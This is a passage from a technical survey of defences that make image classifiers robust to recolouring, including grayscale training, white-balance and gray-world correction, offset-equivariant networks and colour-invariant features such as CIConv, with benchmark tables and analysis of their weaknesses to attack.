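The choice of categories also explains much of the networks' modest loss. The other two networks, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, lost less than 4 points on average. Yet VGG16 lost almost 16 points in Zhang and colleagues' test, which used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and GoogLeNet lost 60 on fruits. With only 16 broad categories, a network that mistakes one breed of dog for another is still marked correct. Colour matters more when the classes are narrow, as with bird species.

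### ImageNet networks in 2026

Newer measurements show that networks trained on colour images still depend on colour, and that adversarial training can increase this dependence. In September 2026, Kihara and colleagues reported grayscale results for nine ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 73.9% in colour to 62.5% in grayscale. The network adversarially trained against pixel noise was 8 points less accurate than the ordinary one in colour and 13 points less accurate in grayscale, where it scored 49.5%.

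Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine texture and so may make it rely more on the remaining cues, including colour. This fits the threat model, since a small change to each pixel can destroy a fine pattern but can barely alter the overall colour of a large area.

A preference for shape over texture did not prevent the loss, so a network with that preference can evidently still rely heavily on colour. Researchers measure the preference with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two objects, the adversarially trained network chose the shape 57% of the time, the highest share of the nine networks, and the ordinary network 21%. A network trained partly on pictures repainted in the styles of artworks chose the shape 43% of the time,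 yet lost almost 10 points in grayscale.

A defender who wants both adversarial training and grayscale input should therefore do the adversarial training on grayscale images, as Laidlaw and Feizi did.

### Retraining on grayscale pictures

Training networks on grayscale pictures recovers most of the lost accuracy. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) trained ordinary ResNets on colour and grayscale versions of six datasets, and presumably tested the grayscale networks on grayscale pictures. On CIFAR-100 the error rate was 32.00% in colour and 32.04% in grayscale. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 7.86% to 8.45%. Singh and colleagues also used three of these datasets, so the two experiments can be roughly compared. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a colour network tested on colour pictures.

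| Collection | Colour-trained network, grayscale test (Singh and colleagues) | Grayscale-trained network (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −29.2 | 0.0 |
| Cats and dogs | −20.9 | +1.1 |
| STL-10 | −6.2 | −0.1 |

The training methods differ, as do the networks used for CIFAR-100, so subtracting one column from the other gives only a rough estimate. But the gap is so large that those differences are unlikely to explain it. On these datasets, nearly all of the first loss seems to come from unfamiliar input.

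Grayscale training slightly reduced the error on two collections, from 25.41% to 24.71% on Stanford Cars, where the task is to name the model of a car, and from 31.52% to 30.38% on cats and dogs. Both changes are within the variation between training runs. It is still reasonable to expect a small gain on cars, because paint colour is a poor guide to a car's model and a network with few training pictures may learn accidental associations between the two. Keeping colour but varying it randomly during training did better, with errors of 22.38% and 30.06%, so removing colour isn't necessarily the best option even where it is mostly a distraction.

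Yang and colleagues found that removing colour lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points, but Laidlaw and Feizi found a loss of 3.9 points in 2019 with a similar network that had almost the same accuracy on colour images. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A defender should probably expect a loss between the two and measure it on their own network.

Kihara and colleagues' results allow an indirect estimate for ImageNet. One of their networks learned the labels from colour pictures and also learned to imitate, on grayscale copies, a second network trained only in grayscale. It scored 74.6% in colour and 69.5% in grayscale. A control that imitated a colour-trained network instead scored 74.7% and 63.0%. Including grayscale pictures in training therefore lowered colour accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised grayscale accuracy by 6.5 points. A network trained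 entirely on grayscale pictures would probably do at least as well on them, which suggests that colour adds no more than about 5 points to a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-34 is small by current standards, and the figure for larger networks could be different.

Face recognition is unusual because it loses almost no accuracy in either experiment. Bhatta and colleagues, whose grayscale-trained matchers did as well as colour-trained ones, also gave grayscale copies to two existing matchers, one of them commercial. The similarity scores for pairs of faces correlated at about 0.97 and 0.96 with the scores for the same pairs in colour, with no consistent shift. Grayscale photographs already in the training data do not seem to explain this. Between 34% and 60% of the people in three popular collections had at least one, but removing those photographs from a training set did not change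 the result.

### What an average can hide

When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies. With K classes, a loss of d points on one class lowers the mean by d/K points. If ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes each lost 60 points, overall accuracy would fall by 0.6 points, which is easy to mistake for variation between training runs.

Small gains in many classes can hide a large loss in a few. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures in each of its 100 classes, and five of those classes are flowers. Suppose grayscale training lowered accuracy by 20 points in each flower class, a loss of 100 pictures in all, but the network got one more picture right in each of the other 95 classes. The net loss would be 5 pictures out of 10,000, or 0.05 points. Yang and colleagues measured a loss of 0.04 points, which is compatible with no harm to any class but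 also with serious harm to the flower classes.

None of their six collections is devoted to flowers, birds or food, where removing colour should reduce accuracy most. Singh and colleagues' results give a rough upper limit on the loss for flowers and birds. Their best colour network scored about 97% on flowers, and the one trained with switched channels scored 85.4% on grayscale flowers without any training on fully grayscale pictures. A network retrained on grayscale pictures should do at least as well, so the average loss on flowers is probably no more than 12 percentage points. The same calculation for birds gives a limit of 32 points, which is too high to be of much use to a defender.

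## Colour constancy preprocessing

Removing colour hurts classification most for classes such as flowers and birds, whose colour helps identify them. Colour constancy preprocessing is meant to keep this information by removing only the colour of the light, as a camera's automatic white balance does. It defends against recolouring only to the extent that the attack resembles a change in the colour of the light.

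### Gains and gray-world normalisation

The usual description of a change of lamp is the von Kries model, in which the new light multiplies each colour channel by its own gain. A pixel with values (R, G, B) under neutral light becomes

R′ = αR, G′ = βG, B′ = γB,

with the same three gains for every pixel. The model applies to linear values, which are proportional to the amount of light that reached the sensor. Ordinary image files use the sRGB format, which stores the values after a nonlinear curve has brightened the dark tones.

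Gray-world normalisation divides each channel by its mean over the picture. It goes back to Gershon Buchsbaum's proposal in 1980 that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey, so that any imbalance between the channel means must come from the light. A gain multiplies a channel's mean by the same factor as its pixels, and therefore cancels:

R′ / mean(R′) = αR / (α · mean(R)) = R / mean(R).

The cancellation is exact for any gains above zero, even if the surfaces don't average out to grey. Whether they do affects only how natural the corrected picture looks. The table shows the calculation for a two-pixel picture under neutral light, under an orange light with gains of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and after a 120° hue shift.

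| Picture | Pixel values | Channel means | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral light | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) | (1.6, 1.0, 0.5), (0.4, 1.0, 1.5) |
| Orange light | (0.96, 0.36, 0.10), (0.24, 0.36, 0.30) | (0.60, 0.36, 0.20) | (1.6, 1.0, 0.5), (0.4, 1.0, 1.5) |
| Hue shift of 120° | (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 1.6, 1.0), (1.5, 0.4, 1.0) |

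Other simple estimators cancel gains for the same reason. The white-patch method, which Edwin Land proposed in 1977, divides each channel by its largest value, and the gray-edge method uses the average difference between neighbouring pixels. Each statistic doubles when the channel doubles, so dividing by it removes the gain. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers all three methods.

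Gray-world normalisation blocks some attacks that grayscale conversion does not. Coloured light and changes of exposure (an equal gain on all three channels) both alter luma, so they still affect a grayscale image, but gray-world normalisation cancels them.

### Recolourings that survive the correction

The search by Hosseini and Poovendran can choose a hue shift of 120°, which reorders the channels. Gains can only rescale each channel, so the correction cannot undo the reordering, as the last row of the table shows. ReColorAdv has even more freedom, because it can change thousands of colours separately, while a change of light has only three adjustable numbers.

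The correction also damages pictures dominated by one colour. If every pixel of a close-up of lemon skin is (0.8, 0.7, 0.2), gray-world turns them all into (1, 1, 1), and it does the same to a close-up of a lime. No estimator could tell from those pixels alone that the lemon is yellow, since a white wall under a yellow light can produce the same values. Real close-ups contain shading and other colours, but a flower that fills the frame will still lose much of its colour. A lemon and a lime on a grey table remain distinguishable, because the table shows what colour the light is.

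If a gain causes clipping, dividing by the mean no longer cancels it exactly. For example, when the red channel of the two-pixel picture, 0.8 and 0.2, receives a gain of 1.5, the brighter value should become 1.2, but the file stores 1.0. Dividing by the mean then gives 1.54 and 0.46 instead of 1.6 and 0.4.

Tone curves can do more damage. Many cameras apply an S-shaped curve that darkens shadows and brightens highlights. With the curve v²(3 − 2v), red values of 0.8 and 0.2 come out in a ratio of 8.6 to 1. If a change of light halves both values before the curve is applied, the ratio is 12.6 to 1. Dividing both values by the same mean doesn't change their ratio, so the two pictures still differ after correction. A pure power curve would be harmless, because (αR)^p = α^p R^p, which is just another gain.

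Cameras also adjust hue and saturation after white balancing, and some adjust tones region by region. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) found that applying three gains, one per colour channel, as gray-world does, did not adequately correct finished sRGB pictures. In their examples, AlexNet still misclassified dogs after a gray-world correction.

An attacker can also exploit the correction itself. If each channel of a picture averages 0.4, raising red from 0.4 to 1.0 in a quarter of the background increases the red mean to 0.55. A grey object elsewhere, with pixels of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), should come out as (1, 1, 1) but comes out as (0.73, 1, 1), a pale cyan. The attacker has recoloured the object without editing its pixels, which would be impossible if the classifier received the uncorrected picture.

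### Learned white balance

Neural networks estimate the colour of the light much more accurately than the simple statistics do. The standard measure of error is the angle between the estimated and true colours of the light, treated as RGB vectors. On ColorChecker, a standard set of photographs with known lighting, Xie and colleagues list a mean error of 7.55° for the white-patch method and 1.58° for C4, a network that refines its estimate in stages.

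Most of these estimators expect raw sensor values. For processed images, Afifi, Brown and two colleagues developed a corrector that finds training images with a similar distribution of colours and uses the corrections that suit them. Afifi and Brown then reversed the method, adding white-balance errors to images to test how such errors affect neural networks.

They started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs. Each had ten other versions, rendered from the same raw data at five colour temperatures (2,850 to 7,500 kelvin) and in two photographic styles. For each version they fitted a 3×9 matrix that predicts the new colours from nine terms: R, G, B, their squares and their pairwise products. The squares and products let the matrix imitate a camera's nonlinear processing, which one gain per colour channel can't do. To make ten miscoloured copies of a new picture, the program finds the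 25 photographs with the most similar colours, averages their matrices for each version with more weight on the closest matches, and applies the results.

Six ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2015 lost 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points of accuracy on such copies. Two networks that label every pixel of a scene lost only about 2.5 points of pixel accuracy when tested on the ADE20K dataset.

Afifi and Brown also built a test set that didn't depend on their own program. They collected 518 raw photographs of the kinds of object in CIFAR-10 and rendered them into 15,098 pictures with Adobe's raw converter. The table gives the accuracy of AlexNet and of a smaller network, SmallNet.

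| Training pictures | Test pictures | SmallNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Automatic white balance | 46.7 | 79.2 |
| Original | Wrong white balance | 40.4 | 73.4 |
| Original | Wrong, then corrected | 46.1 | 77.2 |
| Corrected | Wrong, then corrected | 49.2 | 78.4 |
| Original plus miscoloured copies | Wrong white balance | 49.6 | 78.8 |

Wrong white balance lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Correcting only the test pictures recovered most of the loss, and correcting the training pictures as well recovered more. Training on miscoloured copies worked slightly better than either method of correction, and it needs no correction when the classifier is in use.

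On CIFAR and ADE20K themselves, the comparison covers only changes to the training pictures. Afifi and Brown didn't correct the test pictures because their corrector is too similar to the program that emulated the white-balance errors. Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures, then accuracy on pictures with emulated errors. The ADE20K figures are pixel accuracy for SegNet, another pixel-labelling network.

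| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, SmallNet | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | ADE20K, SegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9 / 65.5 | 93.3 / 79.7 | 76.8 / 52.6 | 60.3 / 55.7 |
| Corrected | 80.1 / 68.3 | 93.2 / 81.1 | 75.7 / 54.3 | 60.5 / 57.9 |
| With random HSV changes | 80.1 / 74.7 | 92.3 / 86.4 | 72.2 / 61.3 | 58.3 / 53.6 |
| With random RGB changes | 78.0 / 76.5 | 92.2 / 87.2 | 72.3 / 64.5 | 54.4 / 53.4 |
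| With miscoloured copies | 80.9 / 78.6 | 92.6 / 88.9 | 73.5 / 67.0 | 59.7 / 58.1 |

Training on miscoloured copies raised accuracy on the miscoloured CIFAR test pictures by 9 to 14 points, but the same program made the training copies and the test pictures, so this gain overstates the method's benefit. On the external photographs, the method beat colour correction applied in both training and testing by less than half a point. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures by 3.3 points.

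Whether to correct the training pictures may depend on the task. *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for networks that reconstruct a scene's lighting from a photograph. Correcting pictures only at test time worked better than correcting them in both training and testing.

All these accuracies are averages over colour casts that a camera could plausibly produce, but an attacker wouldn't have to stay within that range.

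### Building the gains into the network

Cameras produce a fairly narrow range of colour casts. An estimator trained on them can fail badly outside that range, and an attacker could choose a light that falls outside it. In *Offset equivariant networks and their applications*, Cotogni and Cusano (2022) tested Color Cerberus, a small network that estimates the colour of the light, on photographs with artificial coloured lights added. Its median error was 1.9° on the original photographs, 11.5° under moderately saturated lights and 30.3° under strongly saturated ones.

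Their alternative uses the logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition:

log R′ = log α + log R.

A change of light now adds one constant to the whole red channel, another to green and another to blue. Cotogni and Cusano divide each layer's features into red, green and blue groups, and build each layer so that adding a constant to a group in the input adds the same constant to that group in the output. They call this property offset equivariance.

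For a layer that computes weighted sums, the condition is that the weights each output feature gives to inputs in its own colour group add up to one, and the weights it gives to each of the other two groups add up to zero. After each training step, the program adjusts the weights to restore these sums. For other operations, the layer subtracts each group's mean, applies the operation and adds the mean back. The common activation function that replaces negative values with zero therefore replaces values below the group's mean with that mean.

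The network ends with three scores for each class, one per group, and averages them. A change of light adds the same amount, one third of the sum of the three constants, to every class's average. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these averages, so they stay exactly the same for any set of gains.

Cotogni and Cusano tested this with lights of random hue, whose strength they set by HSV saturation. They held value at 1, so at a saturation of 0.9 the weakest channel has a gain of 0.1. Their comparison included an ordinary network, one trained with random colour changes, and one that received pictures corrected by a learned white-balance program with 54 million parameters. The table gives error rates, in per cent, at saturations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9.

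| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8.7 / 12.6 / 29.0 | 24.6 / 26.1 / 31.2 |
| Learned white balance | 9.2 / 9.4 / 11.0 | 25.0 / 25.3 / 26.5 |
| Random colour changes in training | 9.2 / 9.9 / 11.9 | 28.1 / 29.2 / 33.9 |
| Offset-equivariant network | 8.9 / 8.9 / 9.3 | 24.9 / 24.9 / 25.7 |

Offset equivariance reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by about a quarter of a point, far less than grayscale conversion is likely to reduce it on ImageNet. Training with random colour changes looks poor on ImageNet partly because Cotogni and Cusano reused settings they had tuned on CIFAR-10. They chose the lights at random, so the figures are averages. The proof also covers the worst case, as long as the stored values are exact multiples of the originals.

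At full saturation, at least one channel has a gain of zero, so its contents are lost and the CIFAR-10 error rises to 28.2%. Rounding to whole levels does milder damage at lower saturation, as does the small minimum that the network sets for every value to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The test used no gains above one, so it didn't measure the effect of clipped highlights.

A simpler design would give the same guarantee. Subtracting each channel's mean from the logarithm of the image, a form of gray-world normalisation, removes all channel gains exactly before an ordinary network receives the input. Cotogni and Cusano compared their network with a learned corrector but not with this design, so their results don't show that the special layers are necessary for classification.

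### Attacks on the estimate of the light

No one appears to have published a test of an optimised recolouring attack, such as ReColorAdv, against white balance, gray-world normalisation or Retinex methods. Retinex methods split a picture into the light falling on each point and the surface underneath. *ColorFool* (2019), an attack that recolours regions of a picture separately, reports tests against filters, adversarial training and altered training losses, but not against white balance.

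Newer papers address other problems. *RIDE* (2026) uses a Retinex decomposition to find camouflaged objects, and *RL-AWB* (2026) trains a white-balance system for night-time photographs. The case for or against colour constancy as a defence therefore rests on the algebra and a few related experiments.

The closest of these, *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), used real coloured light to attack a network that distinguishes live faces from printed photographs. The attack, AdvColor, first converts a portrait to grey on a computer, multiplies the grey values by three gains, and searches for gains that make the network classify the print as a live face. The search needs only the network's yes-or-no output. The attacker then shines a light of the chosen colour on the print.

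In photographs taken with an iPhone 13 on its default settings, 7% of the prints fooled the network in ordinary light. In the most effective arrangement of coloured light and camera, 96% did, and 88% got through the whole face recognition system. The default settings presumably include automatic white balance, which evidently did not stop the attack. Photographs taken under randomly coloured light fooled two commercial systems less often, 10.6% and 3.2% of the time.

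Cao and colleagues tested ten existing defences, none of which was white balance. The digital version of their attack is almost a pure von Kries change. Gray-world normalisation would therefore turn every tinted copy of the grey portrait back into the same grey picture, and searching for a better colour would achieve nothing. The normalisation would not undo clipped values or the simulated glare that the attack sometimes adds. Real light is harder to correct, because a saturated purple lamp gives off very little green for the correction to restore.

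The estimators are themselves sensitive to brightness. Xie and colleagues rendered 20 artificial scenes under five colours of light, moving a lamp to eight positions in each. They trained six estimators on half of the positions and tested them on the other half, with the light's colour unchanged. Mean errors were 0.1° to 0.8° on the training pictures and 0.8° to 3.0° on the test pictures. Some of that rise is normal for new pictures, and an error of 3° is still small. *CHROMA-MILL* (2026), which studies dim scenes under coloured lamps, also describes this sensitivity as a known problem for learned estimators.

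Xie and colleagues then attacked the estimators directly, with white-box access. They used gradient steps to adjust a 32-segment brightness curve and increase the error in the estimated light. The curve multiplies a pixel's three channels by the same number, so no pixel changes hue, but the estimate can still change. Gray-world has the same weakness. Halving the brightness of the second pixel in the two-pixel picture changes the ratio of the red mean to the blue mean from 1.25 to 1.8, and the correction then tints both pixels. The attack was meant to improve the estimators, and training on the attacked pictures reduced errors on ordinary photographs by about 5%. The experiments did not include a classifier, so they don't show how many labels such an attack would change.

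A complicated correction does not reliably hide the gradient from an attacker. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) attacked camera processing by training differentiable stand-ins for the steps that have no usable gradient. In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide propose a defence that reconstructs raw sensor values from a picture and processes them again, with a white-balance step based on gray-world and white-patch. Against pixel noise of up to 4 levels from an attacker who ignored the preprocessing, a ResNet-101 behind this defence kept between 59% and 66% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 14.3% when the attacker approximated the missing gradients. Adding noise and repeating the processing a random number of times raised it to 38.9%. Plain gray-world normalisation hides the gradient even less, because it consists of a mean and a division, which an attacker can differentiate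 exactly.

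## Colour-invariant features

Gray-world normalisation depends on averages over the whole image, which an attacker can shift by editing the background. Most colour-invariant features avoid this weakness by comparing values within one pixel or between neighbouring pixels. As a result, they discard much of a surface's own colour and brightness and record mainly how it differs from adjacent surfaces.

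### Ratios that cancel the light

These features start from a model of how a pixel gets its value. For a matte surface, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Look Around*, write the value of a channel C as a product of three factors:

C = m · e_C · ρ_C

The shading m depends on the angle between the surface and the light, and is the same for all three channels. The strength of the light in channel C is e_C. The reflectance ρ_C is the fraction of that light the surface reflects, and is the only factor that is a property of the object.

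Dividing one channel by another at the same pixel cancels the shading. Dividing the same channel at two neighbouring pixels cancels the light, provided it is about the same at both. The cross colour ratio, which Theo Gevers and Arnold Smeulders used for object recognition in 1999, does both:

M = (R₁ · B₂) / (R₂ · B₁)

Suppose pixel 1 shows a petal that reflects 0.8 of red light and 0.2 of blue, and pixel 2 shows a leaf that reflects 0.2 of red and 0.1 of blue. The table shows the ratios under white light and under an orange light that halves the blue channel, with and without a shadow on the leaf.

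| Scene | Petal (R, B) | Leaf (R, B) | Petal red / petal blue | Petal red / leaf red | Cross colour ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White light | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| White light, leaf in half shade | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.05) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Orange light | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.05) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Orange light, leaf in half shade | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.025) | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum, log R₁ − log R₂ − log B₁ + log B₂, in which every shading and lighting term is added once and subtracted once.

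The cross colour ratio M blocks more recolourings than gray-world does. Apart from clipping and rounding effects, an attacker can apply any gains to the channels and also brighten or darken each pixel separately without changing M. A hue shift of 120° still changes the ratios, because it gives the red–blue ratio the value that the blue–green ratio had. The ratio also equals 1 for any two greys, so it cannot detect black print on white paper.

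Comprehensive normalisation cancels the same factors but keeps some colour. It alternately divides each pixel by the sum of its channels and each channel by its mean, until the values stop changing. Lengyel (2019), in *Addressing Illumination-Based Domain Shifts in Deep Learning*, tested it by searching for 1,000 objects among photographs taken under different light. When the lamp had moved, the search found 483 objects using raw RGB pixels and 820 using normalised pixels. When the lamp had changed colour, it found 997 using raw pixels and 909 using normalised pixels. The colour changes were evidently mild enough that losing information through normalisation did more harm than removing the effect of the light did good.

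### Edges from the Kubelka–Munk model

The Kubelka–Munk model describes glossy surfaces as well as matte ones, and treats light as a full spectrum instead of three channels:

E(λ, x) = e(λ, x) · [(1 − f(x))² · R∞(λ, x) + f(x)]

Here E is the light of wavelength λ that reaches the camera from position x, and e is the light falling on the surface. A fraction f reflects off the surface as a highlight, without picking up the object's colour. The rest enters the material, which reflects a share R∞ that depends on wavelength.

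On a matte surface f is close to zero. If the light also has the same spectrum everywhere and varies only in strength, i(x), the model reduces to E = e(λ) · i(x) · R∞(λ, x). Differentiating by wavelength and dividing by E gives

E_λ / E = e_λ / e + (R∞)_λ / R∞,

where the subscript λ marks the derivative. The strength i has cancelled. The term e_λ / e describes the colour of the light and is the same across the picture, so differentiating once more, by position, removes it. The result is an invariant called N, which responds to boundaries between materials but not to shadows or the colour of the lamp.

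A camera doesn't record a full spectrum, so programs estimate E and its derivatives from the three channels:

E = 0.06R + 0.63G + 0.27B

E_λ = 0.30R + 0.04G − 0.35B

E_λλ = 0.34R − 0.60G + 0.17B

The first measures brightness, the second compares red with blue, and the third compares red and blue with green. Because each mixes the channels, N does not exactly cancel a gain on a single channel. In one of Lengyel's tests, on computer-rendered digits, a ResNet-18 using N scored 98.2% under the original lamp and 29.6% under a lamp of another colour, while comprehensive normalisation stayed at 98.5%. Lengyel attributes the drop to the unusually thin, sharp edges in these images.

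### CIConv

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *CIConv*, built a family of these edge detectors into a layer that sits between the picture and the first layer of an ordinary network. Their most accurate version, CIConv-W, measures how quickly E, E_λ and E_λλ change horizontally (x) and vertically (y), and divides by brightness:

W² = (E_x² + E_λx² + E_λλx² + E_y² + E_λy² + E_λλy²) / E²

Doubling the brightness of the whole image multiplies the numerator and denominator of W by four, so W stays the same. Uniform brightness scaling is the only lighting change that W cancels exactly.

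The layer then computes log(W² + ε), where ε is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. It subtracts the mean of this quantity over the picture and divides by its standard deviation. The network receives the result, a map of edge strength with one number per pixel. Uniformly white and uniformly grey areas both appear blank in it.

The layer measures the rates of change with Gaussian derivative filters, which blur the picture slightly as they differentiate it. Their width is σ = 2^s pixels. Wider filters suppress more noise but miss small edges and other fine detail. Training adjusts s along with the network's other parameters, and Brouwer's *Unsupervised Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior for Image Classification* describes s as settling on a different value for each task.

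Lengyel and colleagues designed the layer for networks that are trained on daytime pictures but used at night. They trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 daytime photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network scored 80.4% by day and 48.3% at night, and the one with CIConv-W scored 81.5% and 59.7%. Invariants that cancel more of the light's effects scored lower than W. N scored 77.4% and 52.0%, and H, which cancels shading and highlights, scored 75.2% and 50.5%.

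### Accuracy under hue shifts

The formula for W does not cancel hue shifts, but it can preserve edges that grayscale conversion loses. A 240° hue shift erased the green shape on dark blue from the grayscale picture, but the shape's edge remains in W because E_λ and E_λλ still differ across it. Estimated as the size of the step across the boundary divided by the average brightness of the two sides, W rises from about 2.3 to 3.9 after the shift.

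*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* measures how much this helps by testing ResNets on eight image datasets, both with the original images and with hue shifts from −180° to 180°. Each cell gives accuracy on the original images, then average accuracy over the shifts.

| Collection | Ordinary network | CIConv-W | CIConv-W, random colour changes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.79 / 13.41 | 68.71 / 59.03 | 75.05 / 75.66 |
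| Stanford Cars | 76.54 / 55.59 | 79.52 / 78.71 | 81.56 / 81.44 |
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 71.61 / 51.14 | 72.85 / 71.92 | 74.38 / 74.40 |
| STL-10 | 83.80 / 67.60 | 80.71 / 79.92 | 81.88 / 81.54 |
| ImageNet | 69.71 / 54.72 | 65.81 / 64.62 | 65.95 / 65.03 |
| Cats and dogs | 69.87 / 37.56 | 61.53 / 60.54 | 64.23 / 63.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.69 / 85.26 | 75.26 / 74.88 | 77.49 / 77.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.28 / 47.01 | 38.81 / 37.09 | 42.27 / 42.30 |

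Hue shifts lowered CIConv-W's score by less than two points on every dataset except flowers, where it fell by almost ten. This may be because flowers have vivid colours, for which a hue shift changes E a great deal. Training with random colour changes closed the gap.

These figures overstate robustness to an attacker, as any average over fixed shifts does. Training with random colour changes also protects an ordinary network against average shifts. When both were trained this way, an ordinary network beat CIConv-W on the shifted images from five of the eight datasets, including ImageNet and both CIFAR sets.

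### What could explain the losses

Missing colour can explain little of CIConv-W's 18-point loss on CIFAR-10 or its 32-point loss on CIFAR-100. Networks trained on grayscale images lost far less on both datasets, and nothing on cats and dogs, where CIConv-W lost eight points. Most of the loss must therefore come from replacing the image with a map of edge strengths. For instance, a black cat and a white cat look much alike on such a map if their fur varies in brightness by the same proportion.

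Low resolution is a plausible reason for the large CIFAR losses. A filter with a σ of one pixel draws on a patch about six pixels wide, nearly a fifth of the width of a CIFAR image but under 3% of the width of the 224-pixel images that the benchmark used elsewhere. CIConv-W lost only three points on STL-10, which has larger images and nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. But the benchmark also used a different network for STL-10 and did not vary resolution by itself.

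Brouwer varied resolution over a smaller range, halving the day-and-night photographs from 224 to 112 pixels. This lowered daytime accuracy to 68.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 69.8% for one with CIConv-W. At night the two scored 38.3% and 49.4%. CIConv-W kept its advantage, so moderate shrinking does not hurt it more than the ordinary network. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, though, and the layer may fail somewhere between 112 and 32 pixels.

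Noise in dark areas may also reduce accuracy, because dividing by E magnifies small errors wherever E is small. In a 2019 thesis, Lengyel observed that most of these invariants look noisy in the dark parts of example images, but did not measure how much the noise reduces accuracy.

Lengyel's explanation was that networks train less well on invariants, and the thesis includes a partial test of this. Networks labelled every pixel of daytime street scenes and were scored on how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. A network trained on RGB scored 43.0, and one trained on the invariant N scored 40.7. Training the RGB network further on N gave a score of 42.5 on N, which closed most of the gap. With a different normalisation method inside the network, the scores were 49.8 for RGB, 41.2 for N and 43.5 for N after an RGB start, so about three quarters of the gap remained. The gap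 is probably due partly to poor training and partly to lost information. No comparable test covers CIConv-W on CIFAR.

### Attacks on dark and flat regions

The division that cancels the light also amplifies an attacker's changes to dark pixels. Suppose two neighbouring grey pixels are identical, and the attacker makes one of them 2 levels brighter, a quarter of the usual noise budget. That change is 1% of the brightness if both pixels started at 200, but 20% if both started at 10.

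The logarithm increases the effect in areas that were flat. With ε = 0.00001 and W taken as the size of the step divided by the brightness, a flat area gives log(W² + ε) ≈ −11.5 and a strong edge with W = 1 gives about 0. The 2-level step raises the value to −9.1 in the bright area and to −3.2 in the dark one. In a shadow, a change that few people would notice can therefore move a flat area's value almost three quarters of the way to that of a strong edge. A wider filter makes this harder, because the attacker has to change many neighbouring pixels together.

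Faint texture in a dark background can also rescale edges everywhere else in the image, including the object's, because it changes the mean and standard deviation that CIConv uses for normalisation. Every step of the layer is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can find the most damaging changes by gradient descent.

A global recolouring such as ReColorAdv has less freedom because it cannot draw texture on a flat area, but it can still weaken existing edges. For example, adding 25 levels to every channel of every pixel stays within ReColorAdv's RGB bound and incurs no roughness penalty. Two dark greys of 10 and 20 become 35 and 45, so the difference between them falls from 67% of their average to 25%. For two light greys of 200 and 210, it only falls from 4.9% to 4.3%. Dividing by the average cancels a change that multiplies pixel values but not one that adds to them, so a small uniform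 increase in brightness is enough to suppress edges in the shadows.

These calculations show where the layer is sensitive, but not how many labels an attack would change. Neither the day-and-night experiments nor the hue-shift benchmark included an attacker. Lengyel added random noise to N in a network that also received RGB, and the network's score on street scenes fell from 44.9 to 38.7 with one normalisation method and from 49.2 to 49.1 with another. Random noise is a much weaker test than noise that an attacker has optimised.

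### Learned invariants and later work

Hong and colleagues replaced the fixed cross colour ratio with one that the network learns. For each small patch, their module computes a weighted sum of log R and subtracts the same weighted sum of log B, then does the same for the other two channel pairs. The weights can take any values that add up to zero, so light that is constant over the patch cancels out. The subtraction removes the shading. After each update, the program subtracts the mean weight from every weight to keep their sum at zero.

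The module was added to TOOD, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, and tested on photographs taken in poor light. The table gives average precision (higher is better).

| Features added to TOOD | Objects in low light | Faces in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| Fixed cross colour ratio | 73.8 | 64.5 |
| Learned weights, any sum | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Learned weights, sum of zero | 75.2 | 67.4 |

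The zero-sum rule, which makes the features invariant, contributed only half a point on each test. Most of the improvement came from giving the detector extra features it could adapt to the task. The module also passes the original RGB picture to the detector. That is sensible for night photography, but it lets an attacker mislead the detector by recolouring the picture.

Recent work on colour has tended away from strict invariance. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that invariant networks discard information especially valuable for telling similar classes apart. The CIConv results support this only in part. CIConv-W did much worse than an ordinary network on cats and dogs, where the classes are breeds, but two to three points better on flower species and car models. Invariance can evidently help with fine distinctions when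 the training pictures are few and their colours misleading. Equivariant designs aim to keep colour in the network in an organised form, which suits a designer who doesn't know whether colour will help.

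## Hue-equivariant convolution

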